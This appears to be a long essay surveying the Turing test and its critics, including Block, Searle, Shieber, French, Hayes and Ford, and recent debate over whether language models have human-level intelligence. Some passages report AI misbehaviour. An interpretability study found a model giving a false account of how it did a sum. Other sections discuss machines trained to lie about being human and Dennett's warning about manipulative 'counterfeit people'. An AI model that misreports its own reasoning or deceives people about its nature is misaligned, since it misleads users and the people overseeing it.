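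Harnad's other reason was that at least some words must get their meaning from an ability to pick out the things they name, such as horses. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each word would lead only to more Chinese words, and the learner would never find out what any of them stood for. He expected that a machine would need such an ability to pass even the typed test. A machine that passed a long and searching typed test without ever having had senses would therefore be evidence against him.

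At the end of the *Mind* paper, Turing suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English. But he proposed this as a way to build a thinking machine, not as part of the test.

A pass is more convincing in Harnad's version, but we learn less from a failure, because a machine that can prove new theorems and write excellent letters could still fail if it couldn't tie a shoelace.

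### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. Two of the four authors, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, are philosophers. The four define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at sums.

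Their method is close to Turing's, but the machine doesn't have to imitate a human. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people infer whether others understand from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they want to apply the same standard to machines.

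In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The first, called Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. The authors think the leading language models have already reached the first two tiers. Conversation therefore matters much less to their case than it did to Dennett's.

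They also reject the requirement of a body. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example against Harnad, since he learned what words mean as a healthy child, before becoming ill as a young man. In the comments on the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story objects that if general intelligence means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of these involve controlling movement, then the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

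The authors take a similar view of autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this view is too hasty, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. A witness in Turing's game also mostly waits for questions, so if Conner is right, the game does not test everything general intelligence requires.

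*Nature* also published a short response by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had not seen before. This does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. In one study, language models often rated news sources the same as human judges did, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. They also cite medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the data.

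Most of this evidence is itself about behaviour. Researchers discovered the overconfidence by asking about doubtful news sources. An interrogator could do the same, or leave out a key fact and see whether the witness noticed. These findings are a good reason to distrust short, friendly tests and benchmarks that developers can train for, but a much weaker reason to distrust a test that includes such questions. Newer systems may also answer them better. The reply also cites economic studies from 2023 to 2025 to argue that AI can do only a small part of most jobs and has brought few firms meaningful returns. Those studies concern older systems, and firms may be slow to use even a very capable machine.

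The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection on Daily Nous. He thinks it is good reasoning, not bias, to consider where an output came from. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell that fruit grew on a plant, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit. Similarly, knowing that a speaker has a normal human brain and is not cheating with a phone is part of our evidence that the speaker's words come from intelligence.

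Maudlin gives another reason of the kind the third step requires, and it is better than Jefferson's because it does not lead to solipsism. But knowing that imitation fruit exists is a reason to inspect fruit more carefully, and it does not show that every piece is fake. Maudlin himself draws the stronger conclusion that no output could be enough on its own, because Shannon and McCarthy's machine with stored replies could produce the same output.

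Other critics question how the comment uses Turing. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that Turing asks in his 1950 paper whether machines can think, and uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and criticizes their question more than their argument.

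### Short tests and long ones

Few philosophers have argued that the five minutes in Turing's forecast would be enough to show intelligence if an average interrogator spent them on small talk. Dennett came closest to defending a short test, but he wanted interrogators to ask good questions and be free to ask anything. Marcus and his colleagues complain that machines have passed by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible, non-expert judges.

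Harnad wanted no time limit, and compared the typed version to having a pen pal for life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor chose a length in between for their 2002 bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Their rules have three judges each interview one machine and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours.

Some simple arithmetic shows why length matters. Suppose that a thinking witness answers 99 per cent of searching questions acceptably, that an unthinking one answers 90 per cent, and that each answer is independent of the others. A perfect record on *n* questions is then

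(0.99/0.90)^*n* = 1.1^*n*

times as likely from a thinking witness as from an unthinking one. For five questions this is only about 1.6 times, but for fifty it is about 117 times. Someone as cautious as Maudlin might start with odds of a thousand to one against the machine. After fifty good answers, that person should still put the chance that it thinks at only about one in ten.

In practice the answers are not independent. A program that can handle one question about films can probably handle fifty, so the range of questions matters at least as much as their number. An expert can help by asking questions that an unthinking witness would answer correctly much less than 90 per cent of the time.

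The expert's field also matters. Turing's 1952 rule excluded jurors who were expert about machines, but not experts in poetry or chemistry, and the examiner in his dialogue clearly knows something about sonnets. Experts on machines would probably catch more programs, but they might do it by recognising habits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as frequent use of certain phrases.

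## The case that no conversation can prove intelligence

Some philosophers argue that a machine could answer every question well, for as long as anyone liked, and still not think. A longer test with better questions makes it less likely that an unthinking machine will pass by luck, but in their view it still could not prove that a machine thinks. Their two best-known thought experiments involve a machine that retrieves stored replies and a man who follows a computer program by hand.

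### The look-up table machine

Shannon and McCarthy gave the stored-reply machine only a few lines in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block turned it into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first made the view he was attacking as strong as he could by leaving out interrogators, who may be gullible or biased against a machine with an odd style. On this version of the view, intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" so that the definition would cover people who are paralysed and clever people who play dumb.

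Block then described a machine that has this capacity and no intelligence:

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are only so many letters and so much time.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
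3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on like this until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator could say at each point.

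The machine passes because its programmers have already written a sensible reply to every possible remark, taking account of everything said before it. If the interrogator repeats a question, the machine can complain as Aunt Bertha would. Questions about this morning's news need not expose the machine, since the programmers could write its replies as those of a Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for years.

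Block thought that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant on both boards but is no evidence that he is clever.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He did not require the process to resemble ours. He imagined Martians with a very different psychology who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He required only a minimal "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general methods of learning and solving problems, and admitted he could say little more about it. He thought he could reject a definition of intelligence based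 on behaviour alone without having a better one, just as anyone could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive.

Block considered the machine unintelligent because it does nothing except search a list. The pun suggests a slightly different reason, that other people did the machine's thinking, but Block wrote in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

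The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Its behaviour differs from a person's in at least one way, because after an hour it has nothing left to say. Block had replied to a similar point that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. But unlike this machine, a person who can talk for one hour can nearly always talk for two.

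### The size of the table

Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that the interrogator types only the 26 letters and a space. A message of 100 characters then has

27^100 ≈ 10^143

possible forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. With one reply stored on every atom, the table would cover about one message in 10^63, and that is only the opening message.

Most of those messages are gibberish, and the machine could answer them all with "What?". Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, which leaves roughly 2^100, or 10^30, plausible messages of this length. There are enough atoms for a table of that size, but each additional character doubles it, and at about 266 characters, or some 53 words, it would have more entries than there are atoms. For an hour-long conversation, Block considered a rough estimate of 10^1500 strings, based on a hundred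 sentences with 10^15 possibilities each.

These numbers support Copeland's reply that Turing was making a claim only about the actual world. Time is just as serious an obstacle, and in 1952 Turing called it the real technical difficulty. Programmers writing a billion replies a second would need about 40 trillion years to answer the 10^30 plausible opening messages, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

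Block had expected this objection. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample refutes that kind of claim even if it is physically impossible. His logic seems right, but it leaves open the practical question of whether a good performance is reliable evidence of intelligence, since an examiner will never encounter a machine that cannot exist.

Another of Block's suggestions is more worrying for examiners. His machine replies perfectly, but real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block thought it might be physically possible to build a machine that does only as well as they do, by combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with a set of conversational tricks.

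### Conversation as an interactive proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle but argues that this makes no practical difference. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. In such a proof, a verifier keeps asking unpredictable questions until luck is no longer a believable explanation for the right answers, whereas in an ordinary proof one person gives another a chain of reasoning to check.

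Suppose Peter claims that two enormous networks of dots and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria cannot check this herself. She tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ and Peter can tell them apart, he will always be right. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy matches both and he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1/2^k, or about one in a million for twenty rounds.

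In the Turing test, the interrogator is the verifier, and the machine has to prove that it could also have answered the questions nobody asked. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, suppose that a machine would respond sensibly to less than half of all possible lines of questioning, and that interrogators try k of them at random. The chance that it does well on more than three-quarters of these is less than

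e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

A table that passed would therefore almost certainly have to cover at least half of all possible lines of questioning, and half of an astronomical number is still astronomical. Shieber generously allows the table 10^200 bits, more than the universe could hold even with a bit in every smallest region that quantum theory recognises. At one bit per character, this covers

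log₂(10^200) ≈ 664

characters of questioning, which take less than a minute to say. If he had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would still be only about four minutes.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduced the limit further by accounting for communication time, since a table as big as the universe is useless if its replies take billions of years to arrive. This also removes the need to assume an age for the universe. In a 27-second test, only storage within 27 light-seconds matters, and he found that 27 seconds is about the longest test such a table could pass. A table a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could pass only tests shorter than six seconds. In a blog post about the article, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber wrote that a test of a few seconds is "no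 Turing Test at all".

The calculation assumes that interrogators choose at random from everything they could say. Shieber thinks real interrogators can do better by following up on earlier answers, but they can also do much worse. Many begin by asking the witness how it is and where it comes from, and a machine with stored replies to popular questions could get through a good number of these conversations. The limit also applies only to machines that do nothing but retrieve replies, so it does not rule out Block's mixture of stored conversations and tricks. Shieber says he has answered one argument against the test but has not proved that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

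Dennett had suggested a simpler repair to Block: require that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied, correctly, that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. But what happens inside a machine can affect its behavior, and if Shieber's reasoning holds, a few minutes of varied questioning would be enough to show that a machine is not just a lookup table.

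Shieber's comparison implies that only the interrogator gets the proof, because nobody else can be sure that the questions were unpredictable. A published transcript of a brilliant conversation may come from a rehearsed demonstration. The interrogator also has to know that the machine is working alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two tests at once and relays each judge's messages to the other. Both judges would correctly conclude that they were talking to a human being. Anyone could write this program, so even Copeland's claim about the actual world holds only if the machine gets no outside help.

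### Searle's Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that no computer understands anything just by running a program. This claim is much broader than Block's, since Block thought that some symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent.

In his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside send in more Chinese symbols, which he recognises only by their shapes, and he follows the rules to send other symbols out. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are questions and the ones he sends out are answers, as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do, but he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*,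 he was responding to claims that programs such as those of Roger Schank's team at Yale literally understood the sentences they processed. The encyclopedia also traces the idea of a person carrying out a program to Turing's paper machine, whose operator need not know that he is playing chess.

Searle's reasoning has four steps:

1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. Understanding a language involves knowing what its symbols mean.
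3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle's room is meant to support the third step. Its rules could be any program, including one that learns, not just a table of replies. The objection that such a table would be too large to fit in the universe therefore does not answer Searle.

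The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its proponents concede that Searle does not understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he also found it ridiculous that a person and some "bits of paper" might together understand what the person did not. He thought the reply implied that minds are everywhere, since one could describe even his stomach as processing information.

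The stomach is a poor example because it cannot hold a conversation. Memorising the rules does not settle the matter either. If someone asked Searle in English whether he knows Chinese, he would say no, but the same question in Chinese would get a fluent yes, perhaps followed by childhood memories that Searle knew nothing about. His head would then contain two sets of abilities, and his ignorance of Chinese would be evidence about only one of them. The philosopher David Cole makes a related point by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, Cole could still understand English.

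The picture of a man with a rule book also makes the systems reply look sillier than it is. A language model with a hundred billion parameters does roughly two hundred billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a system could understand, so how absurd the idea feels should not carry much weight, though this does not show that the system understands anything.

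According to the robot reply, the man in the room doesn't understand because he is cut off from the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to hamburgers, much as Harnad later required of words. Searle answered by putting the room inside the robot. Some of the incoming symbols now come from the camera, and some of the outgoing ones move the arms, but the man still sees only shapes and understands no more than before. Searle also pointed out that requiring causal connections with the world means giving up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He was right about this, and the robot reply is a better argument for testing robots than for testing machines by typed conversation. His argument about the room inside the robot is less convincing, because it again looks for understanding only in the man.

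If Searle's argument is sound, a computer could pass a Turing test of any length and difficulty without understanding any of it. Passing would still be good evidence that the computer gives good answers. If we did not know how a witness was built, passing might even be good evidence that it understood, until we learned that it was only running a program. The argument would not show that machines cannot think, because Searle believed that brains produce understanding through biological processes and that a machine with the same causal powers could do so too. It also would not limit what computers can do, so they could surpass us at every intellectual task without understanding any of them.

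Searle later described his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support this change. Shieber dismisses the whole argument as resting on an article of faith that is "too woolly to argue against". That is harsh, but the argument does depend almost entirely on its third step, which anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject.

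### Whether language models resemble a look-up table

A large language model computes its replies rather than looking them up. It turns the conversation so far into numbers, then uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. It adds one of those words or parts to the text and repeats the process. It can therefore answer sentences that nobody has typed before.

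Shieber's method also shows that such a model is too small to be a table. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and suppose that each takes up 16 bits of storage. Used purely as a table of replies, that storage would cover about

log₂(1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 44

characters of questioning, or nine words. Models give sensible answers to far longer questions, so they cannot be working by retrieval alone.

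These models might still be closer to Block's mixture of stored material and tricks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested something like this in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of language according to probability, without reference to meaning. The model in the example has 16,000 times the storage that Turing expected a good player to need, and he did not foresee that developers would train such models on trillions of words.

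Models memorise some of this text almost word for word. In "Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models" (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, though the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. An interrogator who asks a familiar question may well get an answer that some person once wrote.

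Researchers can sometimes tell whether a network has memorised its answers or found a method. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network on addition that starts again from zero after 112, much as a clock starts again after twelve. There are only 12,769 such sums, few enough to store easily in a table. The researchers showed the network about 30 per cent of them. At first it memorised these, something like Block's machine, and failed on the rest. After much more training it answered the others correctly too, and the researchers found that it was now calculating the answers with sines and cosines. The network was far simpler than a model that can converse.

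Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of the company's conversational models in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento, so it was combining two facts rather than retrieving one stored reply. To add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit using what the researchers call look-up table features. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

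That last answer supports Block on an important point, because the model gave the right total but a false account of how it got there, and an interrogator would have had no reason to doubt either. A conversation can show that a machine is not a lookup table without showing how it works. Examining a model's internals is not yet a complete alternative, since the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

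Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz draw on this kind of research in "Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has the first if it connects the different appearances of one thing, and the second if it connects facts about the world and keeps track of changes. It reaches the third when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a principle that links them, as Nanda's network did. They argue that language models have structures of all three kinds, but they think this understanding is very unlike ours, partly because a model may use several mechanisms side by side for the same task.

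This comes close to what Block asked for when he mentioned general methods of learning and solving problems. On this evidence, language models probably meet his minimal condition, since they do much more than search a list. It is harder to say whether their processing is rich enough for intelligence, because Block never explained how rich it must be.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this is the wrong place to start. In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), they argue that models have beliefs, desires and understanding, and they reject arguments that a system is "just" a word predictor or a set of calculations. They start with what models plainly do, such as answering questions, and reason that whatever answers questions knows things, and whatever knows things has beliefs. Block's machine is a problem for this approach because it also seems to answer questions. Cappelen and Dever have to say either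 that it has beliefs or that it does not really answer, and the second option depends on what is inside the machine.

More exact tests of behaviour have the same problem. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines a test for any two agents, A and B. An instance of B talks to an unknown partner, which is either another B or an A pretending to be one. A passes if B identifies its partner correctly at most slightly more than half the time. When the researchers ran these games with nine language models, the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard benchmarks. But a big enough table of B's replies would also pass. The result can even depend on a single stored item. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, every B knows a password and asks for it, so a far more capable A fails until someone tells it the password.

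None of this research would have changed Searle's mind. A person with enough paper and several thousand years for each word could carry out every calculation in a language model, including the ones that represent Texas. Anyone who accepts that following rules for manipulating symbols cannot produce understanding will conclude that the model understands nothing, whatever researchers find inside it.

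## The case that the test rewards human likeness and deception

Block and Searle thought a machine could pass the test without having a mind. The cognitive scientist Robert French had nearly the opposite complaint. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass would be intelligent. But he thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, which would make the test useless for detecting any other kind of intelligence.

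### French's rating games

French called a question subcognitive if it reveals associations that people build up over a lifetime and mostly don't notice. In his first example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after just seeing "bread" than after just seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure many such reaction times in a group of volunteers the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and pick the one whose times are closer to the group's as the human.

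He expected critics to object that this has nothing to do with intelligence, so he moved on to questions that look perfectly ordinary. One set makes up his Neologism Rating Game:

1. The interrogator writes fifty to a hundred questions about made-up words. One asks how plausible, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal. Others ask about "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star.
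2. Before the test, she puts the questions to a group of people from the same culture as the witnesses and averages their ratings.
3. During the test, she puts the same questions to both witnesses.
4. She decides that the human is the witness whose ratings come closer to the averages.

"Flugblogs" is a bad name for a cereal because it reminds people of words like "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". As a name for a teddy bear, "Flugly" sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly". It also sounds like "ugly", but for a teddy bear that probably makes people think of the Ugly Duckling. No dictionary lists either word. A programmer could store people's ratings of some invented words, but the interrogator can always invent more.

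French also proposed a Category Rating Game with everyday words, which Douglas Hofstadter had suggested to him. The interrogator might ask how pens rate as weapons, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French thought dry leaves might get 4 out of 10 as hiding places, although no definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them.

He argued that banning such questions would not help, because nobody can separate them from the rest. Seeing slight similarities is a large part of classifying things and making analogies, and a test of intelligence has to include both. Turing's own questions about a spring day and a winter's day are of this kind.

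French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded hallway differently, so it would form different associations, and a good interrogator could tell it from an ordinary person. Yet nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French concluded that the test detects a human way of experiencing the world. But he gave no results from any of these games, so he was guessing how reliably they would expose such a being or a machine.

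### Learning human associations from text

French assumed that a machine could hardly acquire these associations without living as people do. The Canadian computer scientist Peter Turney disagreed. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he put some of French's questions to AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages.

To rate "Flugly" as an actress's name, Turney took the pages that contained both "glamorous" and "actress" and counted how many had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "actress". He found 1 in 12,216. Similar searches gave 4 in 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 421 in 508,833 for a teddy bear. He then rescaled these fractions to run from 1 to 10, which gave the actress 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10. French had ranked them in the same order. Turney's method also rated banana peels 1, radios 4 and coconut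 shells 10 as musical instruments. He fixed the method for each question in advance and allowed himself one try.

This evidence is thin. The single match for the actress came from an advertising campaign for milk, on a page that contained the word "Fluid". Turney's scale always gives the lowest item 1 and the highest 10, so most of the information is in the order. Ordering both sets of three at random would get both right one time in 36. A hospital corridor scored a neutral 5 for its smell only because no page had "nice" or "bad" near it. Turney checked the ratings with an informal survey, not the large poll that French's game requires. Still, he showed that a computer with no body could get some of these associations from what people write.

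Language models learn from far more text and by much more sophisticated methods. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), people chose between pairs of made-up words, and the consensus of three language models matched their choices on 80.8 per cent of 440 items, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers had used language models to generate and screen the words, so agreement might be lower on words that an interrogator invented. *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear* (2024) mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4 and people rated how far words sound like what they mean, and the two sets of ratings correlated moderately. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports a narrowing gap between people and machines on a set of Turing-like tests. In one of them, judges tried to tell people's word associations from those of models such as GPT-3.

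None of these studies played French's game, in which an interrogator uses the ratings to choose between two witnesses. His scoring rule could favour a machine. Suppose the human witness's ratings typically differ from the group's average by 2 points, because people have their own tastes, while a model's differ by 1.5. An interrogator who follows the rule will pick the model as the human. A system trained on the writing of millions of people may well be closer to their average than any one of them. The interrogator could instead suspect whichever witness is too typical, but then she would need to know how much people vary.

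In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine. They suggest that models imitate such answers easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. People have also written about falling off a bicycle and tasting strawberries, which were among French's examples of what a computer would lack.

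So French was probably wrong that a machine must have lived a human life to answer like someone who has. But his conclusion about the test still holds, because a model that does well in his games has absorbed human associations from what people have written. An equally intelligent machine that had never read anything by people would still lose.

### Looking for a difference and not finding one

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought the test was a badly designed experiment. They pointed out that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect the absence of a difference. If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, either the machine is as good as a person or the interrogators did not ask the right questions. To decide which, we need to know what the right questions are, and the test was meant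 to let us avoid arguing about that.

They gave an example from the version of the game with a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tend to use more colour words than men, and may say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man says "red". An interrogator who knows this can catch a man posing as a woman, unless he knows it too and imitates the habit. Researchers will keep finding differences like this, so a player who passes today may fail next year against a better-informed interrogator.

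Statistics can solve part of the problem. If interrogators pick the machine in 50 of 100 games, its true win rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. With 500 wins in 1,000 games, the range is about 47 to 53. No number of games can establish exactly 50, but an experimenter can decide beforehand how small a gap counts as no difference and then play enough games to rule out a bigger one. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a safeguard. Interrogators usually caught it, so they were not just guessing. But catching a crude program does not show that they could have caught a subtle one, and their results are weak evidence of what better interrogators would find.

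Hayes and Ford also complained that the game can test only for complete success. They argued that a man who gave himself away in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, so his score would not show how close he had come. The philosopher Blay Whitby makes a similar complaint in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*. This turned out to be less of a problem than they feared, because even ELIZA wins some games, and a win rate can distinguish a bad imitator from a fairly good one, though it does not show engineers what to fix.

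### Birds and aeroplanes

French imagined a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flying, so they invent a Seagull Test. They watch a seagull on one radar screen and a machine on another, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds also fail, although they can fly. The philosophers say that failing proves nothing, much as Turing admitted that a machine might think without being able to pass his test. But if nothing except a seagull can pass, the Seagull Test is of little use for identifying what can fly.

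Hayes and Ford used the history of flying machines to argue that imitation is a bad goal for engineers as well as a bad test. Early inventors copied birds because nobody knew which features mattered, and even the beak might have been essential for stability. A 1911 textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings. The Wright brothers instead treated lift, power-to-weight ratio and the various kinds of control as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using devices not found in nature, such as box kites and launching catapults. Engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers, and could then recognise it in a gull's wing. The resulting aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, although they cannot land on a branch as birds do.

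Turing conceded that a machine would need to hide some of its abilities. He noted in *Mind* that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, whereas a machine would give itself away by being fast and accurate. Hayes and Ford thought that disguising such abilities was silly to work on if the aim is to build useful machines. They compared it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They argued that the world already has plenty of human minds, and that computers are often valuable because they differ from them.

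It is less clear that the test pushed research towards mimicry. Hayes and Ford cite a 1993 textbook that defined AI as trying to build a system that can reliably pass the test, and a 1994 magazine article that dismissed the field because no program could converse convincingly. These examples show that the test affected how people described AI. But Hayes and Ford also wrote that anyone who declared passing the test an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously, which suggests that few researchers were working on it.

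Language models also partly weaken the comparison with flight. Their developers got very capable general systems by training networks to imitate human writing, by predicting it. Imitation was their training method, however, rather than their goal. Developers then train the models to be useful, and a model with no special instructions will normally admit to being an AI and lose the game. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) likewise recommended computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

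### Lying to the interrogator

An honest machine loses Turing's game as soon as someone asks whether it is a machine. If two machines have the same knowledge and skill but only one is trained to lie about what it is, only that one has much chance of winning, so the game must measure something besides intelligence. Hayes and Ford thought a winner would have to be "an artificial con artist", always aware of the impression it was making and ready to exploit anything mechanical in its human rival's answers.

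The success of a lie also depends on the listener. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in language that is insufficient evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. Even people who know they are talking to a computer may respond this way, a tendency long known as the ELIZA effect. This is mainly a problem for two-party tests, because in a three-party test the tendency also helps the human witness, and the interrogator still has to choose between the two.

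Defenders of the test reply that the deception serves only to make the comparison fair. Orchestras often hold auditions behind a screen so that the judges hear only the playing. As Turney puts it, Turing's teletype screens out information that is irrelevant to intelligence, such as what the participants look like. An audition screen doesn't work if the musician announces who he is, and similarly the machine has to keep its identity secret so that the interrogator will judge its answers as he would judge a person's.

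Lying also helps with only some questions. A machine can invent a childhood in Leeds, but it cannot fake a correct proof, because anything that passed every check would be a proof. Nor can it fake explaining a joke or finding the flaw in an argument. A machine that succeeds on all subjects under persistent questioning must therefore have the abilities it displays. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, called indistinguishability a scientific criterion. He preferred a test that lasts a lifetime, and a trick that worked on every subject for that long would be hard to distinguish from real ability.

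This is a good reply about abilities, but it does not cover games in which the interrogators only make small talk. Jones and Bergen, whose interrogators mostly did that, argue that a machine in a three-party test must seem more human than half of the people it meets, and that superficial tricks alone cannot achieve this. But such tricks could be enough if interrogators judge mainly by style and the machine has been told which style to use. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test may measure humanlikeness instead of directly measuring intelligence.

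Fairness does not strictly require lying either. Examiners can mark unsigned answers from people and machines on their merits, without anyone claiming to be human. An examiner might still guess which answers came from a machine and mark them down, but that is a better reason to choose examiners carefully than to train machines to deceive them.

### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett defended the unrestricted test in 1984 as a strong test of thinking. In 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that machines able to pass for people were "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He called them counterfeit people and wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the article at length.

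He feared that the people, companies and governments controlling such machines could use them to distract and frighten voters, whose consent democracy depends on. People might be talked into policies that made them even easier to manipulate, or they might stop paying attention to anything. He also warned that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. As a remedy, he suggested marking everything a machine produced with something like the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that helps protect them against copying. Computers and phones would detect the mark and warn the user. He wanted severe penalties for removing it, and he wanted companies held liable when people misused their products.

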